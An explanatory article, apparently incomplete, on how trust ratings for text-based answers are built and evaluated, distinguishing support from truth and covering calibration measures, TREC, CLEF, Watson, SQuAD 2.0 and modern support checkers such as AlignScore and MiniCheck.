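# How far an answer taken from a text can be trusted, and what this shows about machine-generated factual claims

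## What does it mean to trust an answer taken from a text?

A trust rating is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that gives the probability that an answer is true. The answers discussed here rest, or seem to rest, on a passage that a person, search engine or language model found in response to a question. A program can produce the rating by comparing the answer with the passage, or someone can base it on a judgment of the source. If a language model wrote the answer, the probabilities it gave to its own words also carry some information about whether the answer is right. In 1950, Glenn Brier published one of the standard measures for testing such ratings, which he developed for weather forecasts.

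Much of the confusion in this subject comes from failing to distinguish whether a text supports an answer from whether the answer is true.

### One question, one passage, one answer

A 2021 Jamaica Observer article about Bob Marley's home at 56 Hope Road in Kingston, Jamaica, contains the sentence "The museum officially opened in 1987." A reader who has only this passage and is asked when the home became a museum will answer 1987.

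That answer is false. The museum opened on 11 May 1986, the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. The Daily Gleaner ran *Marley Museum Opens* (1986) on its front page the next day, with a photograph of the prime minister cutting the ribbon.

Anyone grading the answer 1987 has to judge four separate things: whether the passage supports it, whether the source is reliable, whether the answer is true, and whether it fits the question. The passage supports it, because a reader who accepts the passage has to accept that the museum opened in 1987. A source is reliable if most of its claims are true. A national newspaper probably gets most dates right, and one wrong date barely changes that. The answer is false, however. It fits the question closely enough, though a strict reader could object that the passage dates an official opening and the question asks about the conversion of a house.

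Fit is easy to overlook. The same article also gives the year 1981, when Marley died, and a system that answered "1981" would have copied a year that really is in the text. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe language models doing this: the model picks a name or date out of the passage, and it is the wrong one for the question. The remedy is to join the answer to its question before checking anything. "1981" is only a string of digits. "Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1981" is a claim, a statement that can be true or false, and the passage does not support it. (Joining doesn't catch everything. The passage supports "The tour takes in nine rooms", which may well be true and which answers nothing anybody asked.)

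The New York Times used the Marley question in an investigation of AI Overviews, the summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's results page. The article also appeared in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Google's overview gave 1987 and linked to three pages. One was a Facebook page where Marley's daughter Cedella had posted photographs of a visit, with no opening date. Another was a travel blog that was inexact about the date. The third was the museum's Wikipedia article, which gave both 1986 and 1987.

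With these texts, support and truth can combine in every possible way:

| Claim | Text offered as its basis | Supported? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum opened in 1986 | Daily Gleaner | yes | yes |
| The museum opened in 1987 | Jamaica Observer | yes | no |
| The museum opened in 1986 | Cedella Marley's Facebook page | no | yes |
| The museum opened in 1987 | Cedella Marley's Facebook page | no | no |

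(The Wikipedia article has no row because nobody can accept all of it. A text that gives both years supports each and contradicts each.)

A claim can be supported by a text and still be false, because the text itself may be wrong, sometimes deliberately. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing an article on his own website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He invented a contest in South Dakota and ranked himself first. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. A support checker, meaning a program that scores whether a text supports a claim, would have scored it as supported if it was working correctly.

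An unsupported claim may contradict the text or add information that isn't in it. The Miami Herald article gives an example of contradiction. When asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an AI Overview stated that there was no record of his induction, but linked to the Hall's own website, which lists him as an inductee. Claims that add information are more interesting because they can easily be true. They are common in machine-written answers because of how machines generate text.

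### Where a language model's answer comes from

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (often simply the likeliest), adds it to the text, and repeats. Each step draws from

p(next token | question, tokens written so far)

The model looks nothing up. Whatever facts it can produce sit in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusted.

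Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, puts a search step in front. A retriever finds a few passages and places them before the model together with the question, so that each step now draws from

p(next token | question, passages, tokens written so far)

The passages usually change the probabilities of what the model writes by a lot, but they don't rule out any output. The model can still write a sentence from its parameters or misstate a passage's content, and the paragraph will read just as smoothly.

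Fadeeva and colleagues gave 76 questions, with three Wikipedia passages each, to four small open models released in 2024 and 2025. They split the answers into single claims and labelled each claim for whether the passages supported it and whether it was true. Depending on the model, 89 to 91 per cent of the claims were true, but the passages supported only 35 to 45 per cent. This low share is partly by design, because the prompt asked for half the claims to come from the model's own knowledge. It follows from these figures that, even if every supported claim was true, at least 79 per cent of each model's unsupported claims were also true.

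Google's AI Overviews show the same gap between correctness and support without any such prompt. At the request of the New York Times, Oumi, a company that builds support checkers, ran questions from SimpleQA (OpenAI's set of over 4,000 hard factual questions) through Google. It then had two AI models judge the overviews, one for correctness and one for support. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports that 91 per cent of 1,609 overviews written with Gemini 3 contained the correct answer, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported by the cited pages. Another 52 per cent were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim.

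Correctness here concerns only the one fact requested, while the support check covers every claim in the overview. The 52 per cent therefore includes overviews that take the right date from a good page but add one unsupported remark, so it does not mean that 52 per cent of answers were true but unsupported. The checker was also given only the fragments that Google had marked as sources, and Webb concedes that Gemini may have used more. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for.

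These problems affect the comparison over time less, because they apply to both the earlier and the later results. Oumi could run 158 questions both before and after Google replaced Gemini 2 with Gemini 3, a few months apart. The share of overviews that were correct rose from 89 to 94 per cent, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 per cent.

### Hallucination

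"Hallucination" is the usual word for what goes wrong in machine-written answers, but it is a bad word to reason with because some researchers use it for unsupported claims and others for false ones.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the meaning of "hallucination" changed. Researchers in machine translation first used the term for translations unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if that part is true. When language models began answering questions without a source document, the word came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. In the paper's example, a model reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. This reply is a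 hallucination under the summarisation definition because the text does not support it, but not under the question-answering definition, because it is true.

Another group wants "hallucination" to cover only errors stated with confidence. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) take this view in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these papers, 35 per cent defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

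This would be a quarrel about vocabulary if nobody computed anything from it. But they do. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two meanings down as rules. Let R be the reference answer in a test set and c any claim in the machine's answer; R ⊨ c means that R supports c, and R ⊨ ¬c that R contradicts it. An answer hallucinates in the first sense if it contains

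some c with R ⊭ c

and in the second sense if it contains

some c with R ⊨ ¬c, or some specific factual c that is false

If the reference is "1986" and the machine answers "1986, on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death", the first rule flags the answer because the reference mentions no anniversary, while the second rule accepts it. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers by the second rule, then had seven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 from 2026, label them too. For most pairings of a judging model with an answering model, the judge's labels agreed more with the human labels when its instructions used the second rule instead of the first. The judges had been marking true additions as errors because the first rule required it.

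Inconsistent terms can also make headlines misleading. Webb uses "hallucination" for an unsupported claim, and writes that a third of the claims in AI Overviews are hallucinated. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense will conclude that a third of them are false, which the study did not measure. Fadeeva and colleagues insist on using the word only for false claims. It is safer to use "supported" and "true", and to translate other papers' terms into these. Papers that use "faithful", "grounded" or "attributable" mostly mean supported, and papers that use "factual" mostly mean true, but usage is inconsistent. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), on a question-answering system for modern Greek, scores support and truth separately and notes that a model can be "correct but ungrounded" or "faithful but wrong". However, its example of "faithful but wrong" is a model that misreads its passage,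 and a passage does not support a claim that rests on a misreading of it.

### From support to truth

Support and truth are different properties, but a line of probability theory connects them:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

This equation always holds, since every claim is either supported or not. Fadeeva and colleagues turn it into a rating by estimating each term with a separate method. The equation shows readers where the trust in an answer comes from.

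Suppose a support checker puts the probability of support at 0.9. Claims that this source supports are true 95 per cent of the time, and when the model writes something that the source does not support, it is right 40 per cent of the time. Then

P(true) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.855 + 0.04 = 0.895

Now exchange the source for a poorer one, whose supported claims are true 60 per cent of the time, and leave everything else alone:

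P(true) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58

The support check returned 0.9 both times, but the answer is about a third less trustworthy in the second case. Someone who reads the 0.9 as a trust rating will be roughly right in the first case, by luck, and badly overconfident in the second.

Rearranging the equation shows how much a support check can be worth:

P(true) = P(true if unsupported) + P(supported) × [P(true if supported) − P(true if unsupported)]

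The support check contributes only through the bracketed term, which is 0.55 with the good source and 0.2 with the poor one. If the source were right only 40 per cent of the time, no better than the model's unsupported claims, that term would be zero, and passing the check would not make a claim any more likely to be true.

The bracket can even be negative. The 0.4 above is an invented figure, but in the long answers that Fadeeva and colleagues labelled, unsupported claims were true at least 79 per cent of the time. If we replace 0.4 with 0.8 and keep the poor source at 0.6, the bracket becomes −0.2, and the surer we are that the answer follows the text, the less we should believe it. In the hot-dog contest, for example, a model that ignored the page would have done better.

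P(true if supported) can differ from the overall reliability of the source. A newspaper may get 95 per cent of its dates right but do much worse on the dates that people need to look up, which tend to be obscure.

### Calibration and discrimination

The museum opened in 1986, so an answer giving its opening year is either right or wrong. That one result can't show whether 0.895 was the correct probability to assign to the answer. Such ratings have to be checked over many answers, for two quite different properties.

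Ratings are calibrated if they match how often the answers are true, so that about 80 per cent of answers rated 0.8 are true. Their discrimination is how well they rank true answers above false ones, whatever the exact numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the three usual measures, which need only a rating and a verdict (true or false) for each answer.

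Take twenty answers:

| Rating | Answers | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by rating, takes the gap in each bin between the average rating and the share of true answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. With n_b answers in bin b and N in all,

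ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |share true in b − average rating in b|

Here that is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0 = 0.10. Zero is perfect.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each rating p and its outcome y, where y is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

A true answer rated 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01 and a false one has 0.81, so the errors for the first ten answers add up to 7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81 = 2.50. The errors for the other ten, rated 0.6, add up to 6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36 = 2.40. Dividing the total of 4.90 by twenty gives a score of 0.245, where lower is better.

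AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly drawn incorrect one.

AUROC = P(rating of a random true answer > rating of a random false answer)

The table has 13 true and 7 false answers, which make 91 pairs of one true and one false answer. The true answer has the higher rating in 28 pairs and ties in 45. Each tie counts as half a win, so AUROC is (28 + 22.5) / 91, or about 0.555. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

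So these ratings are somewhat overconfident and barely discriminate. Compare them with other ways of rating the same twenty answers:

| Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6, as above | 0.10 | 0.245 | 0.555 |
| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 in place of 0.9, the rest unchanged | 0 | 0.225 | 0.555 |
| 0.3 for every true answer, 0.2 for every false one | 0.525 | 0.3325 | 1 |

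Rating every answer 0.65, the overall share of true answers, is perfectly calibrated but gives no hint about which answers are wrong. *CALIBER* (2026) warns of this problem and therefore reports AUROC alongside the calibration error. The ratings in the bottom row have the opposite problem. They separate true answers from false ones perfectly, but anyone who took them at face value would reject every answer.

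In the table, the useless constant also gets a better Brier score than the original ratings, 0.2275 against 0.245. The Brier score is often recommended as a measure that can't be gamed, because it is a proper scoring rule, which means that a rater gets the best expected score by reporting its actual probabilities. The constant can still score better because, as *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, the score combines calibration, resolution (how far the groups differ from the overall average) and uncertainty (how mixed the outcomes are to begin with). For the original ratings, these terms give 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275, so the penalty for overconfidence is eight times the credit for telling the two groups apart.

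ECE can also mislead, because it depends on where one draws the bins. If eight of the ten answers rated 0.6 had been true instead of six, both groups would be off by 0.2, in opposite directions, and the ECE would be 0.2. But if all twenty answers were put in one wide bin, the average rating and the share of true answers would both be 0.75, and the ECE would be 0.

These problems also arise in practice. On long answers from one small Llama model, a calibrated rating that Fadeeva and colleagues built had a very low ECE of 0.02, but its AUROC of 0.653 shows that it was weak at separating true claims from false ones. More than nine in ten of the claims were true, so a constant rating near that average would also have had a tiny calibration error. The makers of language models mostly publish neither kind of figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports of nine model families,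 including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

Whether discrimination or calibration matters more depends on the use. An editor with time to check twenty answers out of a thousand needs a good ranking and can ignore the numbers. A patient deciding whether to act on one answer needs the number to match the chance that the answer is right. Calibration is easier to fix, because rescaling the ratings without reordering the answers changes the calibration error but not AUROC. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, where they use 1,000 questions with known answers to tune one constant that stretches or squeezes a model's probabilities. Someone with enough marked answers can therefore correct the numbers when the ratings already discriminate, at least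 for questions like the marked ones, but rescaling can't produce a ranking if every answer is rated 0.65.

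## How did question-answering systems rate their answers before large language models?

Question-answering systems in the 2000s were built mainly around search. They sorted the question by type (who, when, how many), searched a large collection of articles, and pulled out a name, date or number that matched the type. They could almost always return an answer, whether or not it was right, so evaluators began to ask them to also indicate how likely each answer was to be right.

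### Putting the surest answers first

TREC is a series of text-search evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. In 2002, its question-answering track required systems to answer 500 questions from a collection of about a million newswire articles, giving exactly one short answer to each. Under the rules set out in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (Voorhees, 2003), each team had to submit a supporting article with each answer and rank its 500 answers from most to least confident. The correct response was "NIL" for the 46 questions with no known answer in the collection.

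Human assessors marked each answer right, wrong, not exact or not supported. An answer marked "not supported" was correct but received no credit because the cited article did not back it up. Answers therefore had to be both true and supported, and Oumi applied much the same test to Google's overviews in 2026.

The confidence-weighted score goes down the ordered list and, at each rank i, takes the share of right answers so far. It then averages these shares over all N questions:

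confidence-weighted score = (1/N) Σ (number right in the first i) / i

Suppose two systems each answer two of three questions correctly, but place the mistake differently:

- right, right, wrong: (1/1 + 2/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.889
- wrong, right, right: (0/1 + 1/2 + 2/3) / 3 = 0.389

The first answer on the list affects every term of the sum and the last affects only one, so a mistake made with high confidence lowers the score more than one made with low confidence. In the 2002 results, a run with 54.2 per cent of its answers right outscored one with 58.0 per cent because it ordered its answers better.

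The score uses confidence only to order the answers, so it doesn't measure calibration. It also combines the quality of the ordering with the number of right answers. To separate the two, *TREC2002 QA at BBN*, by Xu, Licuanan and colleagues at the research company BBN, compares each run's score with those of a random order and a perfect order. If a fraction *a* of the answers is right, a random order scores *a* on average, and a perfect order scores about *a* × (1 − ln *a*) when there are many questions.

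| BBN run | Share right (random order) | Score | Perfect order | Part of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles only | 0.186 | 0.257 | 0.498 | 23% |
| With web search | 0.284 | 0.499 | 0.641 | 60% |

The first run estimated the probability that an answer was right by averaging three frequencies, which the team had counted on questions from earlier years:

P(right) ≈ ⅓ P(right | verb match) + ⅓ P(right | words matched) + ⅓ P(right | question type)

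"Verb match" means that the answer plays the role in its sentence that the question asks about. For "Who killed X?", it should be the subject of "killed". On the earlier questions, answers that passed this test were right 49 per cent of the time, and the others 23 per cent. The second frequency is 0.34 when a question has four content words and all four appear near the answer. The third is 0.39 for questions about a person. An answer that meets all three conditions gets (0.49 + 0.34 + 0.39) / 3, or about 0.41. That is probably too low, because three good signs together should usually count for more than the best one alone, and an average can never exceed its largest term.

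The web run dropped these features. It counted how often the answer appeared in Google's result summaries and checked whether the first system had found the same answer in the news articles. These two measures ranked the answers far better than the grammar of a single sentence did.

The human verdicts were themselves uncertain. Three assessors independently judged each of 15,948 answers, and they disagreed on 1,886. The share is small because most answers were plainly wrong. Of the 3,725 answers that at least one assessor marked as better than wrong, they disagreed on about half. Many disagreements were about form, such as whether "Kidman" is enough when the answer is Nicole Kidman. The ranking of the systems hardly changed with the assessor, but one assessor's verdict is a less reliable check on the rating of a single answer.

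### Letting a second program judge

The TREC systems rated their own answers. From 2006 to 2008, the European evaluation campaign CLEF gave this job to a separate program. UNED, the Spanish university that organised the task, describes it on its page *Answer Validation Exercise*. The program received a question, another system's answer and a supporting text, and had to accept or reject the answer.

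In one example, the question is who Yasser Arafat was, and the answer is "Palestine Liberation Organization Chairman". The text is a news sentence about President Clinton's appeal to Arafat to resume peace talks. It mentions the title in passing, right before the name, and a program has to recognise that this is enough to support the answer.

In 2006 the organisers first turned each question into a pattern with a gap. "What is Atlantis" became "Atlantis is ___", and software put the answer into the gap. Joining the question and answer in this way, as described earlier, reduced the task to deciding whether a text implies a statement, which researchers were already studying under the name of textual entailment.

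Later participants also had to attach a confidence score to each verdict, from 0 ("not sure") to 1 ("completely sure"). The score applied to the verdict rather than to the trustworthiness of the answer, so a program could reject an answer with confidence 1.

Most answers deserved rejection. In a Spanish training set that UNED built from real systems' answers, the text supported only 676 of 2,804. A program that rejected everything would have been right 76 per cent of the time and of no use to anyone. The organisers therefore scored the acceptances, using precision P (the share of accepted answers that deserved it), recall R (the share of deserving answers that the program accepted) and their harmonic mean:

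F = 2PR / (P + R)

On the Spanish set, accepting every answer gives a precision of 0.24, a recall of 1 and an F of 0.39. In the 2007 English exercise, where good answers were even rarer, the best program reached an F of 0.55, with a recall of 0.71 and a precision of 0.44, which means that more than half of the answers it accepted were bad. Programs of that period could help filter answers, but their approval was not reliable.

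A validator that rejects every candidate leaves the question unanswered, and ordinary accuracy treats that as a mistake. Anselmo Peñas and Álvaro Rodrigo, two of the organisers, proposed a remedy in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response* (2011). Their measure, c@1, credits each unanswered question at the system's overall rate of success. With n questions, of which the system answers n_R correctly and leaves n_U unanswered,

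c@1 = (1/n) × (n_R + n_U × n_R / n)

A system that answers all 100 questions and gets 50 right scores 0.5. If it withholds 20 of its 50 wrong answers, it scores (50 + 20 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.6. A system that declines every question scores 0.

Under this measure, answering a question instead of declining it raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds n_R / (n + n_U), where n_R and n_U are counted over the other questions. A system that gets half of its questions right should therefore decline when its chance is below about 0.5, but one that gets 90 per cent right should decline when its chance is below about 0.9. The threshold depends on the system's own record, not on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

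### Watson

The most elaborate rating system of the period belonged to Watson, the IBM machine that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in February 2011. The host reads a clue, and the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may answer. The contestant gains the clue's dollar value for a right answer and loses it for a wrong one, so Watson needed a usable estimate of the probability that its answer was right within about three seconds.

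*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) discusses the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". Watson analysed the wording, then searched its stored texts and collected several hundred candidate answers, here including Nixon and Ford. Quick tests cut a typical list to about 100. Watson then searched again for each remaining candidate, this time requiring the candidate's name to appear in the passage alongside words from the clue. One result was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

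More than 50 components scored each candidate against such passages. One counted the words that the clue and passage shared, giving more weight to rare words. Another looked for similar sequences of words, such as the date. Nixon and Ford scored almost equally on both because they appear in the same sentence. A third compared the grammatical structure of the clue and passage, and favoured Nixon because the clue describes the person who was pardoned. Others checked dates, geography and the reliability of the source.

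A formula then turned the scores into one number. Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, and kept getting the best results from logistic regression:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_M x_M))

Each x is a score, and each β is a weight that training sets. To show the effect with invented numbers, let β₀ be −4 and let the weights be 2 for shared words, 1 for similar sequences and 3 for grammar. Nixon scores 0.9 on all three. The sum is −4 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 2.7 = 1.4, and the confidence is 0.80. Ford scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, which gives a sum of −1 and a confidence of 0.27. (The two add up to more than 1 because the formula treats each candidate separately.)

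IBM's system used 550 features for each candidate answer. IBM trained it on about 25,000 old clues, which yielded 5.7 million question-candidate pairs, with about 94 wrong candidates for every right one. The training labels recorded whether each candidate was correct, so the weights measured how strongly each kind of support had indicated that an answer was true.

Many of Watson's scorers produced no score for a given clue, since a date scorer, for example, needs a date. Gondek and colleagues gained 2.4 percentage points of accuracy by changing how the system filled in missing scores, partly by treating the absence of a score as evidence. Other components checked whether a candidate was the right type of thing, such as a city or a president. Murdock and Tesauro, in *Statistical Approaches to Question Answering in Watson*, found that these components improved precision more when Watson could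 skip its least confident 30 per cent of questions than when it had to answer everything. The components therefore improved Watson's confidence estimates as well as its choice of answers.

Ferrucci and colleagues report precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, at several points. A team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system, to the quiz.

| Contestant | Questions answered | Precision |
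|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Watson, 2010 | 100% | close to 67% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74-game champion | 62% | 92% |

The human figures aren't quite comparable, because people could answer only when they won the buzzer. Watson's 2010 figures show that its confidence helped predict which answers were right. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 60 right by answering only the 70 it was most confident about, at 85 per cent accuracy, and about 67 right by answering all of them. So only about a quarter of the 30 answers with the lowest confidence were right.

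Watson normally buzzed when its confidence passed about 50 per cent. If a right answer gains D dollars and a wrong one loses D dollars, the expected gain from answering is pD − (1 − p)D = (2p − 1)D, where p is the probability of being right. This is positive when p is above one half. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, note that Watson was slightly overconfident when its confidence was near 50 per cent. Near the end of a game the threshold could change a lot, because the consequences of a mistake depended on the scores. In one last-clue situation it was 0.12 when Watson had just under a rival's 13,000 dollars and 0.65 when it had just over.

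The learned weights suited *Jeopardy!* but did not transfer well to other questions. When IBM ran the system on TREC questions in 2008, its accuracy was about 35 per cent, compared with more than 50 per cent on *Jeopardy!*. Its accuracy on TREC rose above 60 per cent after the team added components built for TREC and retrained the ranking on TREC questions.

### When the passage has no answer

By 2018 neural networks were the dominant method for a narrower task, reading comprehension, in which a program gets a paragraph and a question and marks the words that answer it. The standard test was SQuAD, built on Wikipedia paragraphs. Every question in its first version had an answer in the paragraph, so a program only had to find the likeliest stretch of text. It divided a fixed total probability among the available stretches, so one always ranked first even when none answered the question.

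In *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), Pranav Rajpurkar, Robin Jia and Percy Liang removed the guarantee that the paragraph contains the answer. For SQuAD 2.0, they had crowdworkers write more than 50,000 questions that the paragraph seems to answer but doesn't. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and, a few words later, the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, which the paragraph never gives, but the name of the Act is close enough to be mistaken for the answer.

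Systems now needed a score for "no answer" and a threshold for when to decline. The test's F1 measure counts the words that an answer shares with the reference answer. On unanswerable questions, it gives full marks for declining and zero for any answer. A strong system that had scored 86 on the old test scored 66 on the new one. People scored 89.5 on the new test, and a program that always declined would have scored 49. ALBERT, a Google model, passed the human score in 2019 with 92.2.

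This was progress in recognising whether a paragraph supports an answer. SQuAD 2.0 does not test whether the paragraph itself is correct, so a system with a perfect score would still take the answer 1987 from the Jamaica Observer.

### Questions unlike the training data

SQuAD 2.0 also drew its training and test questions from the same kind of source, whereas real users ask other kinds of questions too. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020), Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang trained a reading-comprehension model on SQuAD and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other question sets, including trivia and questions about news. The model was overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct.

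The researchers' remedy was to train a second, much smaller model, called a calibrator, to predict whether the main model had made a mistake. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the main model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on answers to questions from SQuAD and one of the other sets, then tested it on a third. When 80 per cent of its answers had to be right, the system could answer 56 per cent of questions using the calibrator and 48 per cent using the main model's own probabilities. Out of 1,000 questions, the calibrator gave 64 more right answers and 16 more wrong ones.

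Despite its name, the calibrator improved discrimination, which rescaling alone can't do. It could reorder the answers because it used other information, such as passage length. Training it on examples of the main model failing on unfamiliar material also helped, even though the test used a different kind of unfamiliar material.

### What carried over

Today's support checkers perform the same task as the systems in the Answer Validation Exercise, but with far better language models. Developers also still train small models on answers marked right or wrong to predict mistakes, as IBM did and as Kamath, Jia and Liang did.

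Watson could compare Nixon with Ford because it listed both as candidate answers and scored each one. A language model usually writes a single answer, perhaps a paragraph containing twenty claims, without alternatives to compare them with. Checking answers is also harder now. IBM had 25,000 clues, each with a known short answer, but anyone who wants to train a system to rate paragraphs must first split them into claims and then find out which are true.

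The older systems also worked from texts that people had chosen. NIST used articles from three news organisations. IBM's team built Watson's library from encyclopedias, dictionaries, newswire and related web pages, and Watson had no access to the web during play. A false story posted online the day before, such as one about an invented hot-dog contest, could not have entered either collection.

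## How can a program check whether a text supports an answer?

In CLEF's 2007 exercise, the best English program accepted more bad answers than good ones. Today's programs do much better, but it is hard to say how much better because people often disagree about whether a text supports a claim.

### What counts as support

In research on textual entailment, a text can entail a claim (support it, in the sense used so far), contradict it, or do neither. "The museum officially opened in 1987" entails that the museum opened in the 1980s, contradicts the claim that it officially opened in 1986, and neither entails nor contradicts the claim that it has a gift shop. Most support checkers have only two labels, so they mark both contradicted and unmentioned claims as unsupported.

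Human raters need a simpler instruction, and *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives one for a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. The rater judges whether it is accurate to say "According to this text", followed by the claim. The formal definition requires that a "generic hearer" would affirm that sentence "with a chosen level of confidence".

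That wording leaves room for ordinary inference. In one of their examples, a text gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader also has to know that these films make up the trilogy and assume that all three times are for the cinema versions. Most people would probably accept the claim, although the text doesn't strictly entail it.

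The test is demanding in other respects, since every part of a statement has to pass. Raters applied it to 200 summaries that journalists had written of their own news articles. Of the summaries they found understandable, only 54 per cent passed, compared with 99 per cent for a program that copied sentences from the articles. The journalists had added information that may well have been true but was not in the articles.

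### Making the claim stand alone

Turning an answer into a claim that a program can check may require more than replacing a pronoun with a name. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies "he was 25 years old". "George Harrison was 25 years old" would still be incomplete, because it leaves out when he was that age. The full claim is "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". The text supports it, giving his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968.

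The raters first read each answer without the source and said whether they understood it. The researchers found this order crucial because raters who can see the source use it to fill gaps in a vague answer.

Programs also seem to supply missing context. *MiniCheck* (2024), by Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett, describes a test in which GPT-4 rewrote claims so that they made sense on their own. It changed between 11 and 57 per cent of the claims, depending on the collection, but the checkers became no more accurate. The researchers suggest that models infer the missing context well when the text and the claim are about the same thing. That inference is least reliable when the search step has found the wrong page. If the passage is about a different Harrison, it may support "he was 25", but about the wrong man. Fadeeva and colleagues avoid this by putting the question in front of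 each short answer before running their support checker.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes the text and the claim as input and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, say 0.85 for "entails", 0.05 for "contradicts" and 0.10 for "neither". The support score is the probability of "entails". The classifier learns from pairs of statements that people have labelled.

This works well on pairs like those the program was trained on. *Text Alignment Is An Efficient Unified Model for Massive NLP Tasks* (2023) reports that RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, correctly labelled 90 to 91 per cent of pairs in SNLI and MNLI, two large standard collections. On ANLI, whose writers set out to fool existing classifiers, it got 73 per cent right in the first round of questions and about 48 per cent in the two later rounds, compared with about 33 per cent for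 guessing.

The pairs in these collections are mostly a sentence or two long, whereas a supporting text can run to pages and one sentence of an answer can contain four facts. To test checkers on such material, Tang, Laban and Durrett combined ten existing collections into LLM-AggreFact. Its test set has about 13,000 claims, mostly machine-written, each with a document and a human verdict. They measured

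balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected)

A program that accepts everything scores 50 per cent. An entailment classifier with 11 billion parameters scored 61.

### Small models built for the task

AlignScore, from 2023, starts from RoBERTa but learns from 4.7 million examples drawn from seven tasks, including entailment, question answering, paraphrase and summarisation. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) explains how it handles long texts. It cuts the text into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best chunk for each sentence, and averages:

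AlignScore = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ a(chunk j, sentence i)

Here n is the number of sentences, and a is the model's probability that the chunk supports the sentence. Suppose an answer has two sentences whose best scores are 0.98 and 0.10. The average is 0.54, so a user who accepts everything above 0.5 will accept an answer that is half unsupported. Taking the maximum over chunks can also miss support that is spread across several of them. If one chunk says that the Marley museum opened on the fifth anniversary of his death, and another says that he died in 1981, only the two together support 1986 as the opening year.

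The makers of MiniCheck tried to teach a small model to combine evidence in this way, at least within one document. Real mistakes are expensive to collect and label, so they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 manufacture examples. One method starts from a claim, such as "The museum is in Kingston and opened in 1986":

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, such as "The museum opened on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death" and "Marley died in 1981".
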